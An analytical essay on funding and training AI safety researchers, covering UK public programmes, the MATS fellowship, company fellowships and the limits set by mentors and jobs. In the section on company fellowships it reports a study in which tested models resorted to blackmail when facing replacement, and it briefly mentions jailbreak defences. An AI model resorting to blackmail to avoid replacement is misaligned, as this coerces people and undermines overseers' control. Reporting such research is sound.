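The King's and Imperial centre considers an AI system safe when "we can provide some assurance about the correctness of its behaviour". Most people who study frontier models would accept that definition, but the centre concentrates on a different kind of system, symbolic AI, in which people write down what a system knows and the rules it follows. For example, a program that routes trains might contain a rule that two trains may never be on the same stretch of track at the same time. A researcher can work out whether any sequence of events would break the rule, and if none would, she has proved that the program obeys it.

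A frontier model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can find a rule among them that stops the model from lying. Researchers can test it on thousands of examples, but they cannot prove how it will behave in general. Someone who has spent four years on logic and planning would still have to learn most of what interpretability researchers do.

Some of the centre's students work much closer to frontier models. Shahin Honarvar built a systematic test of how well language models write code, and Shuyin Ouyang studies how AI systems reuse existing code. The older methods help here because a program follows explicit rules even if a neural network wrote it, so a researcher may be able to prove something about the program without understanding the network. Other students work further from frontier models. Wenxi Wu worked on planning robots' movements, and Muhammad Malik,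 according to STAI CDT, explored what workers think of agricultural robots. The centre chose which projects to publicise, so these examples don't show how common each kind is.

King's announced the centre a week after OpenAI unveiled GPT-2, an early language model that could write a plausible paragraph. Few people then expected language models to dominate the field. The centre fixed its theme in 2019 and graduates its last students in 2027, so it will probably train some of them for a field that has since changed direction. The government could not easily have avoided this, because students will not enrol without several years of guaranteed funding.

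### What a doctoral student costs

In early 2026 UKRI invited universities to bid for a single new laboratory for fundamental AI research. UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab* sets out a separate grant for training students, so their cost is unusually easy to see. The grant is worth up to £1.9 million over six years for at least ten students. Each doctorate takes four years, and students can start in either of two academic years.

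If the laboratory takes ten students and gets the full grant, each student costs £190,000, or £47,500 per year of study. At the minimum rates for 2026/27, the student's stipend is slightly less than half of the yearly amount.

| Cost of one student over four years | £ |
|---|---|
| Stipend, at 21,805 a year | 87,220 |
| Fees, at 5,238 a year | 20,952 |
| Running the programme, at the maximum allowed | 35,000 |
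| Left for research expenses, higher stipends and other costs | 46,828 |
| Total | 190,000 |

At £190,000 each, the 65 students at King's and Imperial would cost about £12 million.

But the £190,000 excludes much of the cost of training someone. The university can't charge supervisors' time to the grant. The laboratory must have the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers to support the students, paid for by a separate research grant. The government also provides up to two million hours a year on the specialised chips used to train AI models.

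Suppose a professor who costs £150,000 a year gives each student a twentieth of her time, worth £7,500 a year. If six postdoctoral researchers cost £80,000 a year each and spend a tenth of their time teaching the ten students, that adds £4,800 per student. If the students together use a twentieth of the computing, and an hour of computing costs £1.50, that adds another £15,000 each. Over four years these extras come to about £109,000, which raises the cost per student to roughly £300,000.

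Students also bear part of the cost of their training, as Becker would have predicted. Someone who could earn £65,000 a year gives up about £43,000 a year before tax by living on the minimum stipend. Over four years, that comes to £173,000, nearly as much as the training grant provides per student.

Little of this spending is likely to produce safety researchers. UKRI wants the laboratory to develop new kinds of AI in areas that companies neglect, and it has set no other research priorities. A student there could work on safety, but only if the laboratory's leaders were interested.

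### The Alignment Project

AISI funds safety research directly. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems act as people intend, with £15 million from governments, companies and donors. The fund received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications.

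By February 2026 new contributors had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI's share was £5.6 million and the projects were in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from DSIT, the science department that then oversaw AISI.

Applicants first sent a short proposal. Those on the shortlist then had four weeks to improve it with help from a "research sponsor", an expert assigned by AISI. A panel then judged the full applications, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Grants of £50,000 to £1 million can pay salaries, and successful teams may also get computing resources and further advice. The help with proposals is itself a little training, which 41 shortlisted teams received without winning a grant.

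The guidance said that people "just beginning to explore" the subject were welcome, but it also said that applicants should provide five earlier publications or similar outputs and that each team's track record would be judged. These terms suit established researchers who are new to AI safety better than people new to research. The winners include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who will study how rules and incentives could help people control AI systems, and Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who are trying to make the results of training a model more predictable.

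Romer worried that research money would merely raise the pay of existing researchers. The Alignment Project partly avoids this by paying economists and mathematicians to enter the field. Some of them can also supervise students, which a beginner couldn't do for years.

AISI has published the number of projects but not how many students or newcomers they employ. If each project spent £300,000 on staff who cost £100,000 a year, the 60 projects together could employ 90 people for two years. If a third of those were new to the field, the fund would have brought 30 people into it. The true number could easily be half or double that. If AISI had spent the whole £27 million on doctoral students at £190,000 each, it could have paid for 142, but they would have needed supervisors, and the research would have started later.

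AISI also runs a Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000, for work on problems such as the misuse of AI. According to AISI's *Grants*, applicants should propose research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This is a sensible test, but applicants have every reason to claim they meet it. The claim is believable for an economist who would otherwise be studying auctions, but weaker for Bengio's laboratory, LawZero, which won an Alignment Project grant and has since secured far more money from Canada and Germany.

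AISI and DSIT both promised a second round for summer 2026, but by August AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was "unlikely" that year, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. The delay matters more for training than for research, because a professor can finish a project on one grant but can hardly offer someone a four-year doctorate without knowing whether there will be another.

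### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contributed. If the companies influence which projects get funded, they could steer researchers away from questions that might embarrass them.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's grant does not "influence the existing process" and only allows AISI to fund more projects that had already passed expert review. Applications closed in September 2025, five months before OpenAI announced the grant, so its money can't have affected what most people proposed. But Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had been contributors since the launch. At the average grant size, OpenAI's money paid for about 12 of the 60 projects.

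The main safeguard in AISI's guidance is that the final panel must be independent of the research sponsors, so the experts who helped to write a proposal cannot approve it. This does not protect against the funders, who may each score applications "according to their own criteria". A company could presumably do so in a way that avoids paying for a study of its own models' failures. There is no evidence that any company has done this, and AISI could still pay for such a study with public money. The AI Safety Fund lacks that protection because company executives now manage it.

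The Alignment Project's advisers include a scientist at Google DeepMind; Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024; and Bengio, whose laboratory received a grant. Bengio may well have stayed out of that decision. AISI would struggle to find experts without such ties in so small a field, so it would help to publish which advisers stepped aside from which decisions.

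Companies can also influence research by suggesting a division of labour. OpenAI argues that outsiders should do conceptual and theoretical work, because they often find it hard to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. This is partly true, and theory may be valuable if today's methods fail. But if outsiders follow the advice, the companies will do most of the research on what their own models get wrong.

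The developers' control over their models probably matters more than their grants, because AISI could replace the £5.6 million from its own budget but has no substitute for access to the models. It can test unreleased models only because the developers let it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

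The government is relying more on AI companies in other areas. In October 2026 it announced a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. The government will spend £100 million on the laboratory, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models (HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026)). Credits cost a company less than their face value. They also give researchers a reason to build their work around that company's models, which would make switching harder later.

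AISI could reduce the risk for its own grants fairly easily. It could let companies contribute without letting them score applications, and use only public money for projects that examine a contributor's models.

### AISI as an employer

AISI has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, worked at both. In these cases the government hired away researchers whose training the companies had paid for.

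AISI's job adverts in 2025 offered most technical recruits between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service. But at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its grant, £145,000 is about $194,000, less than half the $400,000 that an AI company might pay in the earlier example. AISI also offers early access to models from several developers, which no single company can match, and a chance to influence government policy.

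Less experienced recruits at AISI learn to test dangerous capabilities by working beside people who have done it before. This is general training that an AI company would value highly. It isn't publicly known how many of AISI's staff have left for AI companies. If one in ten of its technical staff did so each year, AISI would be training about ten people a year for the companies it tests. The public would still benefit if those who left kept doing safety research, but AISI would lose people who could check the companies' claims from outside. Staff who hope for a job at a company may also be reluctant to criticise it.

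The government is also trying to attract younger people. The UK government's *Top talent backed with master's funding* describes the Spärck AI scholarships, which provide £17.2 million to put at least 100 students through master's degrees in AI. The first scholars were due to start in October 2026. They may get a placement at AISI, but most of the other hosts are companies with little connection to safety research, such as the security firm Darktrace. In the same release, the government announced £25.2 million for Turing Pioneer Fellowships, which pay established professionals in any field to learn AI and apply it to a problem in that field. A cryptographer could use a fellowship to move towards AI safety, but nothing in the scheme encourages this.

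### What the Burnham government changed

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT. Most of its work went to a new business department, but AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work (Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*). Narayan became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet.

The move brings AISI closer to the prime minister, but it could lead staff to leave. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, warned that civil servants leave when faced with random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The risk is greater at AISI than in most of the civil service because its researchers could earn much more elsewhere.

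The government then gave AISI an additional £120 million in the autumn Budget, nearly two years' spending at the £66 million annual budget given in Mint's *AI oversight*. Professional Security's *Budget comments* also reports £40 million for a new unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue, which will recruit from much of the same pool of people as AISI. In October, Britain and Canada agreed to explore staff exchanges between their institutes, which would spread expertise without adding to the total number of researchers.

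The Treasury's plans include training in chip design and a centre in Manchester for government experts in cybersecurity and AI, but no new doctoral places in AI safety. If AISI spent half its extra money on researchers who cost £150,000 a year each, it could employ another 200 people for two years. York's centre takes 12 students a year, many of whom won't be technical researchers. AISI would have to recruit almost everyone else from AI companies, other universities or short donor-funded fellowships.

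## AI safety fellowships paid for by donors and AI companies

Many people enter AI safety research through a fellowship, in which donors or an AI company pay for them to work on a research project for a few months. One of the largest programmes is MATS, a non-profit with offices in Berkeley and London. It has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021, according to *Applying to MATS*. In 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year (*MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*).

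### How MATS trains people

Applicants to MATS describe their background and take a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experiments, rather than theory or policy, also take one or two assessments of their research judgment and technical skill. The programming test takes three to five hours. Successful applicants then apply to individual mentors, who come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent groups such as Redwood Research. Mentors often interview applicants before ranking them, applicants rank the mentors, and MATS matches the two sides.

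A fellow then spends ten to twelve weeks on a research project with her mentor. She runs the experiments and writes up the results. The mentor might point out a problem she could have taken a month to notice alone, such as an experiment that can't distinguish between two explanations. Afterwards she can apply for funding to continue for another six to twelve months. MATS advertises no service obligation.

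MATS had about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 and made 120 offers, so roughly one applicant in 18 was offered a place, according to an unsigned analysis of its application data (MATS, 2026). Three cohorts earlier, it had only 878 applicants (MATS, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*).

Each MATS fellow in winter 2027 gets a $19,200 stipend, a $24,000 computing budget, and free housing and food. Ryan Kidd of MATS put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800 in the online thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*. The stipend and computing budget alone come to $43,200, before housing, food or staff, so either the cost has risen or fellows leave some of their computing budget unspent. Even at $43,200 each, a cohort of 120 would cost about $5.2 million.

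MATS gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that advises very rich donors. The mentors are volunteers, so AI companies contribute their employees' time. If a mentor who earns $400,000 a year spends a tenth of her time on a fellow for three months, her employer gives up about $10,000 worth of her work.

### Would the fellows have become safety researchers anyway?

MATS reports that 75 per cent of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. About a tenth of alumni have helped found organisations or research teams, including Apollo Research. There seems to be no reliable figure for how many work at frontier AI companies. That figure would show how far donors are paying to train staff for companies that could afford to train them themselves.

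MATS picks promising people who already want to do this work, so the 75 per cent doesn't measure how much difference the programme made. In results from a survey of alumni about two years ago, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Fewer than half of alumni answered, and "possibly" is a weak claim. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, one respondent wrote that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. That is more convincing than a percentage, but one case can't show what happened to most fellows.

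Thirty per cent of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters (2026) argues in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway. That may be right, but their answer shows only that the stipend made little difference to whether they took part, and they might still have needed a mentor to enter the field.

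Thomas-Walters, a programme evaluator, audited 17 training programmes in AI safety and found that none had published a comparison with the applicants it rejected. She suggests tracking people who narrowly missed a place, much as Jacob and Lefgren did with applicants for medical research grants. MATS would be a good place to try this because it had about 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, and they were probably not much weaker than the last people to get offers. In earlier cohorts, application information explained at most about a quarter of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, so luck probably decides many close cases.

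Suppose that, eighteen months later, 75 per cent of the last 60 people admitted work in AI safety, compared with 50 per cent of 60 people on the waiting list. The fellowship would then have changed the careers of about a quarter of those it admitted. If the same held for all 120 fellows, 90 would work in AI safety, but MATS would have added only 30 researchers to the field.

| One cohort of 120 fellows, costing $5.2 million | Working in AI safety | Cost for each |
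|---|---|---|
| All fellows who work in the field | 90 | $58,000 |
| Those who would not have done so without MATS | 30 | $173,000 |

With groups this small, chance could easily move the difference by 17 percentage points either way, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling data from several programmes. The result would also apply best to people near the cut-off. The strongest fellows may do the most important research, but they are also the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

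Some rejected applicants try again. About 26 per cent of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before (MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*), and others presumably join a different fellowship. The comparison would then show the effect of winning a particular place at a particular time, and understate the combined effect of fellowships. It could also overstate the gain, because if a fellow gets a job that someone on the waiting list would otherwise have got, the gap between the two groups widens although the field hasn't grown. To detect this, researchers would have to ask employers whom they would have hired instead.

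Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field quickly, not to be the only reason they enter it. If the fellowship brought each of 120 people into the field six months early, it would add 60 years of research at a cost of about $86,000 per year of research, plus salaries. A study could measure the time saved by comparing how soon fellows and rejected applicants find their first job in the field. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail several times but never published the results. Other donors, and governments deciding whether to copy MATS, could learn a good deal from those results.

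### A short course and a doctoral fellowship

ARENA teaches the engineering skills that safety research requires, in cohorts of about 30. It should be easier to expand than MATS because it doesn't need a research project and a mentor for every student. But the skills it teaches are also the most general ones that safety researchers use. Thomas-Walters counts ARENA among the few programmes whose published reports make fairly modest claims and discuss some of their limitations, though ARENA's reports don't include a comparison group either.

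The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced technology, has paid for much longer training. Since 2021 it has funded doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers who study how to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe, and some who study AI governance. According to Future of Life Institute's *Fellowships*, the institute will take no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it has given no date for reopening. The last deadline for technical doctoral students was in November 2025. Students who planned to apply in autumn 2026 must now find other funding, and may end up writing a thesis on a subject the new funder prefers.

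### Why companies train people they don't employ

AI companies pay to train outsiders, which seems odd if firms are reluctant to train their own staff because rivals might hire them. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced a similar fellowship in April, and its first fellows started in September.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
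| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months |
| Pay | $3,850 a week | A monthly stipend |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Credits for OpenAI's models and other support |
| Current or next cohort | Starts January 2027 | September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Expected result | Public research, such as a paper | A paper, benchmark or dataset |
| Fellows later hired by the company | Over 35% | Too early to know |

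The pay in the Anthropic column comes from Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. That is about $65,000 over four months, and the computing budget adds $60,000, so Anthropic spends around $125,000 on each fellow, not counting her mentor's time. If 35 per cent of fellows join the company, it spends about $357,000 for each person it hires. That seems expensive as a way to recruit, unless the company also learns something or gets useful research from the fellows it doesn't hire.

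Other companies help outside researchers but offer them little training. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells access to Tinker, a service for adjusting AI models. Its *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. A beginner might learn a lot by using the credits, but she would need to find a supervisor and cover her own living expenses.

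### A fellowship as a trial period

A company that hires a researcher after one round of interviews can easily make a mistake, but after working with someone for four months it can tell whether they are good at research. This seems hard to predict from a test. Over three MATS cohorts, scores on a standard programming test helped to predict who got a place but not how highly mentors rated them afterwards (MATS). MATS has no ratings for the people it turned away, so the test may still have screened out weak programmers.

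Suppose a company has 100 candidates, 35 of whom would make good researchers, but can't tell from their applications which ones. It will make $500,000 from each good researcher it hires and lose $400,000 on each unsuitable one before she leaves. A fellowship costs $125,000 per person and reveals which candidates are good.

| Million dollars, for 100 candidates | Hires all of them | Runs a fellowship first | Runs a fellowship, but rivals hire half of the good ones |
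|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from good researchers | 17.5 | 17.5 | 8.75 |
| Loss on unsuitable ones | −26.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of the fellowship | 0 | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Total | −8.5 | 5.0 | −3.75 |

The fellowship would be worth running even if it taught only general skills, or nothing at all, because the company is paying for information about the candidates. These fellowships are therefore weak evidence that companies would pay for training that didn't help them choose whom to hire.

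Poaching still matters because, as the last column shows, the fellowship loses money if rivals hire too many of the good researchers. Anthropic doesn't seem to have this problem now. An earlier version of its advertisement said that over 40 per cent of fellows had received full-time offers, and over 35 per cent have since joined. The two figures may cover different cohorts, but they suggest that most people who get an offer accept it. By then, fellows have spent months working with Anthropic's researchers, and other companies have had less chance to get to know them.

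### Free training at temporary-help agencies

The closest carefully tested precedent comes from American agencies that hire out office workers to other companies. Most of these agencies offered free training in computer skills without requiring workers to stay, even though workers could take those skills to any other employer. Autor (2001), in *Why Do Temporary Help Firms Provide Free General Skills Training?*, proposed that the training helps agencies attract able workers and identify them.

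He explains this by assuming that training is worth more to able workers. An agency can then attract them, without testing anyone, by offering training with lower starting pay. Suppose one agency pays $12 an hour without training, and another pays $11 with it. Over 1,000 hours, a worker who chooses the second gives up $1,000. If the training later raises an able worker's earnings by $2,000 and a less able worker's by $500, the able worker gains $1,000 by choosing it and the less able worker loses $500, so only the able worker has a financial reason to choose it.

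The agency then learns more about each worker from her training and her work. For a while it knows more than other employers do, so it can pay a good worker less than she produces and use the difference to recover the cost of her training. Acemoglu and Pischke used the same kind of private information to explain German apprenticeships, but here the training itself helps to produce the information. The agency also sells this information, because its clients pay for workers it has already screened.

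Autor tested the model with data on wages and training from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of temporary-help agencies. Agencies that offered training attracted more able workers but paid them less after the training. This is hard to reconcile with Becker's theory, in which trained workers earn the full value of their output. The data also supported the model's prediction that competition between agencies raises wages and increases training (Autor).

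The agencies chose whether to offer training, so those that did may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as the kind of clients they served. But such a difference would have to explain why more able workers went to the agencies that later paid them less.

Anthropic's fellowship resembles this arrangement. It attracts people willing to accept less money for a while, since $3,850 a week is about $200,000 a year, half of what an AI company might pay a researcher in the earlier examples. It also lets Anthropic assess fellows before deciding whom to hire. But Anthropic's private information about them probably doesn't last as long as an agency's did, because over 65 per cent of fellows have published work from the fellowship, which any rival can read. A computer course also cost an agency far less than $125,000.

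MATS resembles the agencies in a different way, because it screens people for many employers, though it doesn't charge them. Of the 123 people who responded to a survey of MATS alumni in late 2025, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger résumé, and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor (MATS). The respondents were probably the more successful and enthusiastic alumni. Even so, part of what fellows gain from MATS seems to be proof of their ability rather than an increase in it. That proof saves employers time on hiring, but a government that wanted more skilled researchers should be careful not to count it as training.

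### Recruits, research and reputation

Companies may also run these fellowships to recruit staff, and the evidence for this is strong in Anthropic's case. Its advertisement asks for people interested in working there full-time. Applicants don't need a doctorate or experience in machine learning, and past fellows have come from fields such as physics and cybersecurity, so the company can reach people who would not have applied for an ordinary research post. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, a notice for engineering students, also lists fellowships in reinforcement learning and in making machine learning systems run well. Any AI developer needs expertise in these subjects, which suggests that Anthropic finds fellowships useful for hiring in general.

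Anthropic also gets research it can use. One fellow developed a method that can block a whole class of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic made this method an important part of its own safeguards. Fellows also tested 16 models from several companies in a simulated office and found that some, including Anthropic's, resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. Anthropic published these results even though they were unflattering.

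A desire for outside research explains OpenAI's fellowship better than it explains Anthropic's. OpenAI describes its fellows as external researchers and gives them no access to its internal systems. The fellowship is therefore less useful as a job trial, because fellows will work under different conditions from employees. But their OpenAI mentors could well recommend some of them for jobs. The number of fellows OpenAI hires from the first group in 2027 should help show whether outside research or recruitment matters more to it. Thinking Machines' grant program is also consistent with a desire for outside research, since it gives the company no obvious way to judge whether someone would be a good colleague. The grants also introduce researchers to the company's product.

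Reputation may also play a part. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that OpenAI announced its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that it had disbanded two of its safety teams. The timing looks convenient, but OpenAI had already set the dates and arranged office space in Berkeley, which almost certainly took more than a few hours. *The New Yorker*'s article may therefore have affected when OpenAI announced the programme more than whether it ran it. A company that cared only about appearances could also have chosen something cheaper than paying people for five months.

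Anthropic probably runs its fellowship mainly to find and try out recruits, and the fellows' research helps to justify the cost. Neither benefit depends on public support, so a government that subsidised a fellowship like Anthropic's would probably get little additional training for its money.

### What is left for public money

The programmes that companies run are all short. Four months may be long enough for a good programmer to finish a project that an experienced researcher designed, but it is unlikely to be long enough to learn to choose problems independently, abandon the ones that fail and supervise other people. A MATS fellow who gets the longest extension has about 15 months. A company has little reason to pay for much longer, because it will usually know whom it wants to hire well before then. A doctorate lasts around four years, but the Future of Life Institute's pause removes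 one of the few private sources of money for doctorates in this field.

Most of the fellowships are also based in the same two places, the Berkeley area and London. MATS and Anthropic provide offices in both, and OpenAI provides them in the Berkeley area. MATS pays for travel and, if necessary, an American visa. OpenAI lets fellows work remotely, as does Anthropic if they are in Britain, Canada or the United States. A remote fellowship can help a talented student in Nairobi or São Paulo, but when it ends she still has no colleagues nearby and no local professor who can train the next student. A government can pay for a supervisor and several students at a university there.

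Companies also strongly influence what fellows study. Anthropic's mentors propose the projects, and fellows choose among them. Fellows can still report unflattering findings about AI models, as the blackmail study shows, but they probably have less freedom to investigate the company itself, for example by checking whether its published safety tests give the same results when outsiders repeat them. MATS has mentors from independent organisations who could supervise such a project. But many of its other mentors work for AI companies, and a fellow who hopes to join one may prefer a less contentious subject. Public money would help only if the people who awarded it didn't depend on the companies' goodwill. AISI, for example, relies on that goodwill for access to unreleased models.

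A few donors have great influence over both training and jobs. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, which also funds MATS, made its largest AI safety grant so far, giving $160 million to a new research organisation called Resolution, enough to pay for about 30 MATS cohorts. According to *When you donate can matter more than where*, about half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from AISI, and the other half from Timaeus, a research group that MATS alumni helped to start. The grant will create jobs for fellowship graduates, but it has also helped a private organisation hire experts away from a public one. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, MATS would have trouble replacing the money, and some of its alumni would lose their employers at the same time.

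A short fellowship can survive an interruption in funding fairly well, because a donor who withdraws after one cohort leaves no one partway through. Doctoral training is more fragile. If a university admits ten students a year to four-year doctorates and a donor who pays annually stops after two years, twenty students are left with unfinished theses and no income. Governments can do the same damage, as the closure of Natcast and the cancelled job offers to American cybersecurity scholars show. The safest arrangement is for the funder to set aside the full cost of each doctorate when the student starts, so that everyone admitted can finish even if the funder supports no further students.

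## Whether money for training is what limits the number of safety researchers

Paying for more training enlarges the field only if a lack of training money is keeping it small. If supervisors or jobs are scarcer than money, a government that funds more training places could repeat what happened in the United States around 1970, when universities had trained more physicists than employers wanted to hire.

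### How many safety researchers are there?

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in September 2025, twice the estimate for 2022. Another 500 worked on policy, advocacy and other non-technical subjects. The author found organisations using Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI search tool, and estimated the staff of each from its website. The estimates for technical organisations add up to 620 people, and a curve fitted to the data since 2010 rises by 21 per cent a year.

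The list overcounts some groups and undercounts others. Apart Research appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The total also includes staff of MATS and of shared offices, some of whom run programmes rather than do research. But the list counts only 50 technical people at AISI, which has recruited over 100, and just 85 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined.

A university researcher who commented on the analysis thought it counted people at organisations that call themselves safety organisations. Many academics do the same work without using the label. The researcher also suggested looking at Chinese institutes. The author agreed that the method misses people who split their time between safety and other research.

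Other figures don't settle the matter. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The essay *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gives a range of 1,100 to a few thousand. That lower figure matches the 2025 count, so it is probably not independent.

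The true number may be higher. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a small training organisation, now work full-time in AI safety. If the field had only 1,100 people, almost all of them would have taken a BlueDot course. Either the field is larger or BlueDot's figure includes jobs that the 2025 count left out. If 3,000 people work in the field and the technical share is the same as in the 2025 count, about 1,600 of them do technical research.

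### A fixed number of mentors

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders about the people they needed. Many organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise juniors, even when they had money to hire. A senior researcher can supervise only a few beginners well. These are impressions from a small sample, and MATS asked for donations at the end of its report. But the finding is fairly credible, because MATS trains beginners and has no obvious reason to exaggerate how hard it is for employers to take them on.

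Suppose a programme has a budget B, each fellow costs c, and M mentors can each supervise k fellows a year. The number of fellows it can train is whichever is smaller:

B/c or M × k.

If 100 mentors each supervise three fellows at a time, in three cohorts a year, they can supervise 900 fellows a year. At MATS, each fellow's stipend and computing cost $43,200. At that rate, a programme would need more mentors to spend more than about $39 million a year on fellows.

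| Annual budget | Fellows the money would pay for | Fellows the mentors can supervise | Fellows trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 462 | 900 | 462 |
| $40 million | 925 | 900 | 900 |
| $80 million | 1,851 | 900 | 900 |

Doubling the budget from $20 million to $40 million nearly doubles the number of fellows, but doubling it again to $80 million adds none. The programme could give each mentor more fellows, but each fellow would learn less. It could also offer senior researchers more money to become mentors, but they would then have less time for their own research. If each fellow takes a tenth of her mentor's time, the 100 mentors already give up a combined 30 years of research time every year.

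Money can still help if it pays for something other than stipends. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) describes a shortage of research managers, who help researchers plan and finish their projects. A good manager has to understand the research but doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher, so project managers and executive coaches from other industries could do the job. If managers took over enough supervision that each mentor could take five fellows instead of three, the same 100 mentors could train 1,500 people a year. But managers are hard to find because most people who care about AI safety would rather do research than manage it.

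Experienced people from other fields could fill some of these posts sooner than today's fellows. But *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* points out that fellowships suit them badly, because they have to leave their jobs and take a large pay cut for about three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. It proposes inviting people with strong records to a weekend workshop, then giving grants to those who want to change careers and helping them find colleagues.

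The essay also suggests that a week's reading and a weekend's teaching would be enough to prepare them. This is more plausible for managers and communications staff, the essay's main subject, than for anyone who would supervise experiments. One reader was still sceptical, and thought that some of the obstacles usefully select for people who are committed to the work, although these obstacles also select for people without children or a mortgage.

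### Are there jobs for the people who finish?

80,000 Hours reports that Kairos and Constellation, two organisations that support newcomers, expect fellowships to train about 2,000 safety researchers in 2026. That is more than three times the number of technical researchers in the 2025 count.

At 21 per cent annual growth, a field of 620 people would add about 130 posts in a year, and a field of 1,600 would add about 340. Employers also replace people who leave, and the field may have grown faster in 2026. Some fellows complete more than one programme or go back to a doctorate, so fewer than 2,000 people will be looking for work. Even so, there appear to be several fellows for each new post. MATS reports that most of its earlier participants now work in the field, but it is among the most selective programmes, and its record can't be typical if these numbers are roughly right.

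Job advertisements give a similar impression. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 vacancies at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6 per cent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had an explicitly senior title such as director. Eleven advertisements gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median was four. The sample is small, and many job titles do not indicate seniority. Employers also fill jobs without advertising them, often with people they already know.

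Employers nevertheless complain that they can't find staff. 80,000 Hours says that hundreds of people may apply for a job but only a few have the skills the employer wants, and those few often have several offers. The shortage of supervisors is part of the reason. An organisation whose senior staff have no time to teach will hire only people who can already work independently, so good beginners don't get the experience that would qualify them. MATS Research also found some larger organisations that had enough supervisors but couldn't hire because of internal limits on staff numbers.

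Some employers told MATS Research that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. These trials could match more people to existing jobs, but would hardly train anyone. Employers say they lack people who can work without supervision, and longer training might produce more of them.

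A funder could also pay for junior jobs, including part of a supervisor's salary. This would cost much more than a fellowship, but it would give a beginner two or three years to become independent. Donors seem to have money for it. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but only a tiny number of advisers can find and check projects. Coefficient Giving published the article to recruit such advisers, so it naturally stresses how badly the field needs them, and donors may not give as much as they hope to. But a government fund would need the same expertise to judge applications, and would have to recruit from the same small group.

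### Computing and access to models

The cost of computing power does limit the number of people who can train. Computing power is expensive, but anyone with enough money can buy it. A MATS fellow's computing budget is larger than her stipend, so a public programme that paid only for living expenses would cover less than half of what she needs.

Access to frontier models is harder to buy. MATS Research distinguishes research, which tests new ideas, from the engineering that puts a safety measure into a company's product. An engineer might make a model refuse dangerous requests more often, then find that it has become worse at writing code or following harmless instructions. People outside the frontier companies can't study this work properly, and the companies usually give it to engineers they already employ. A university fellowship could teach someone to invent a safeguard, but not how to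 add it to a model used by millions of people.

Employers suggested giving fellows a shared computing cluster and a large codebase that many people work on at once. Fellows would learn to navigate unfamiliar code and change it without breaking other people's work. A group of universities could build this with public money, but examining unreleased models would still require the developers' permission.

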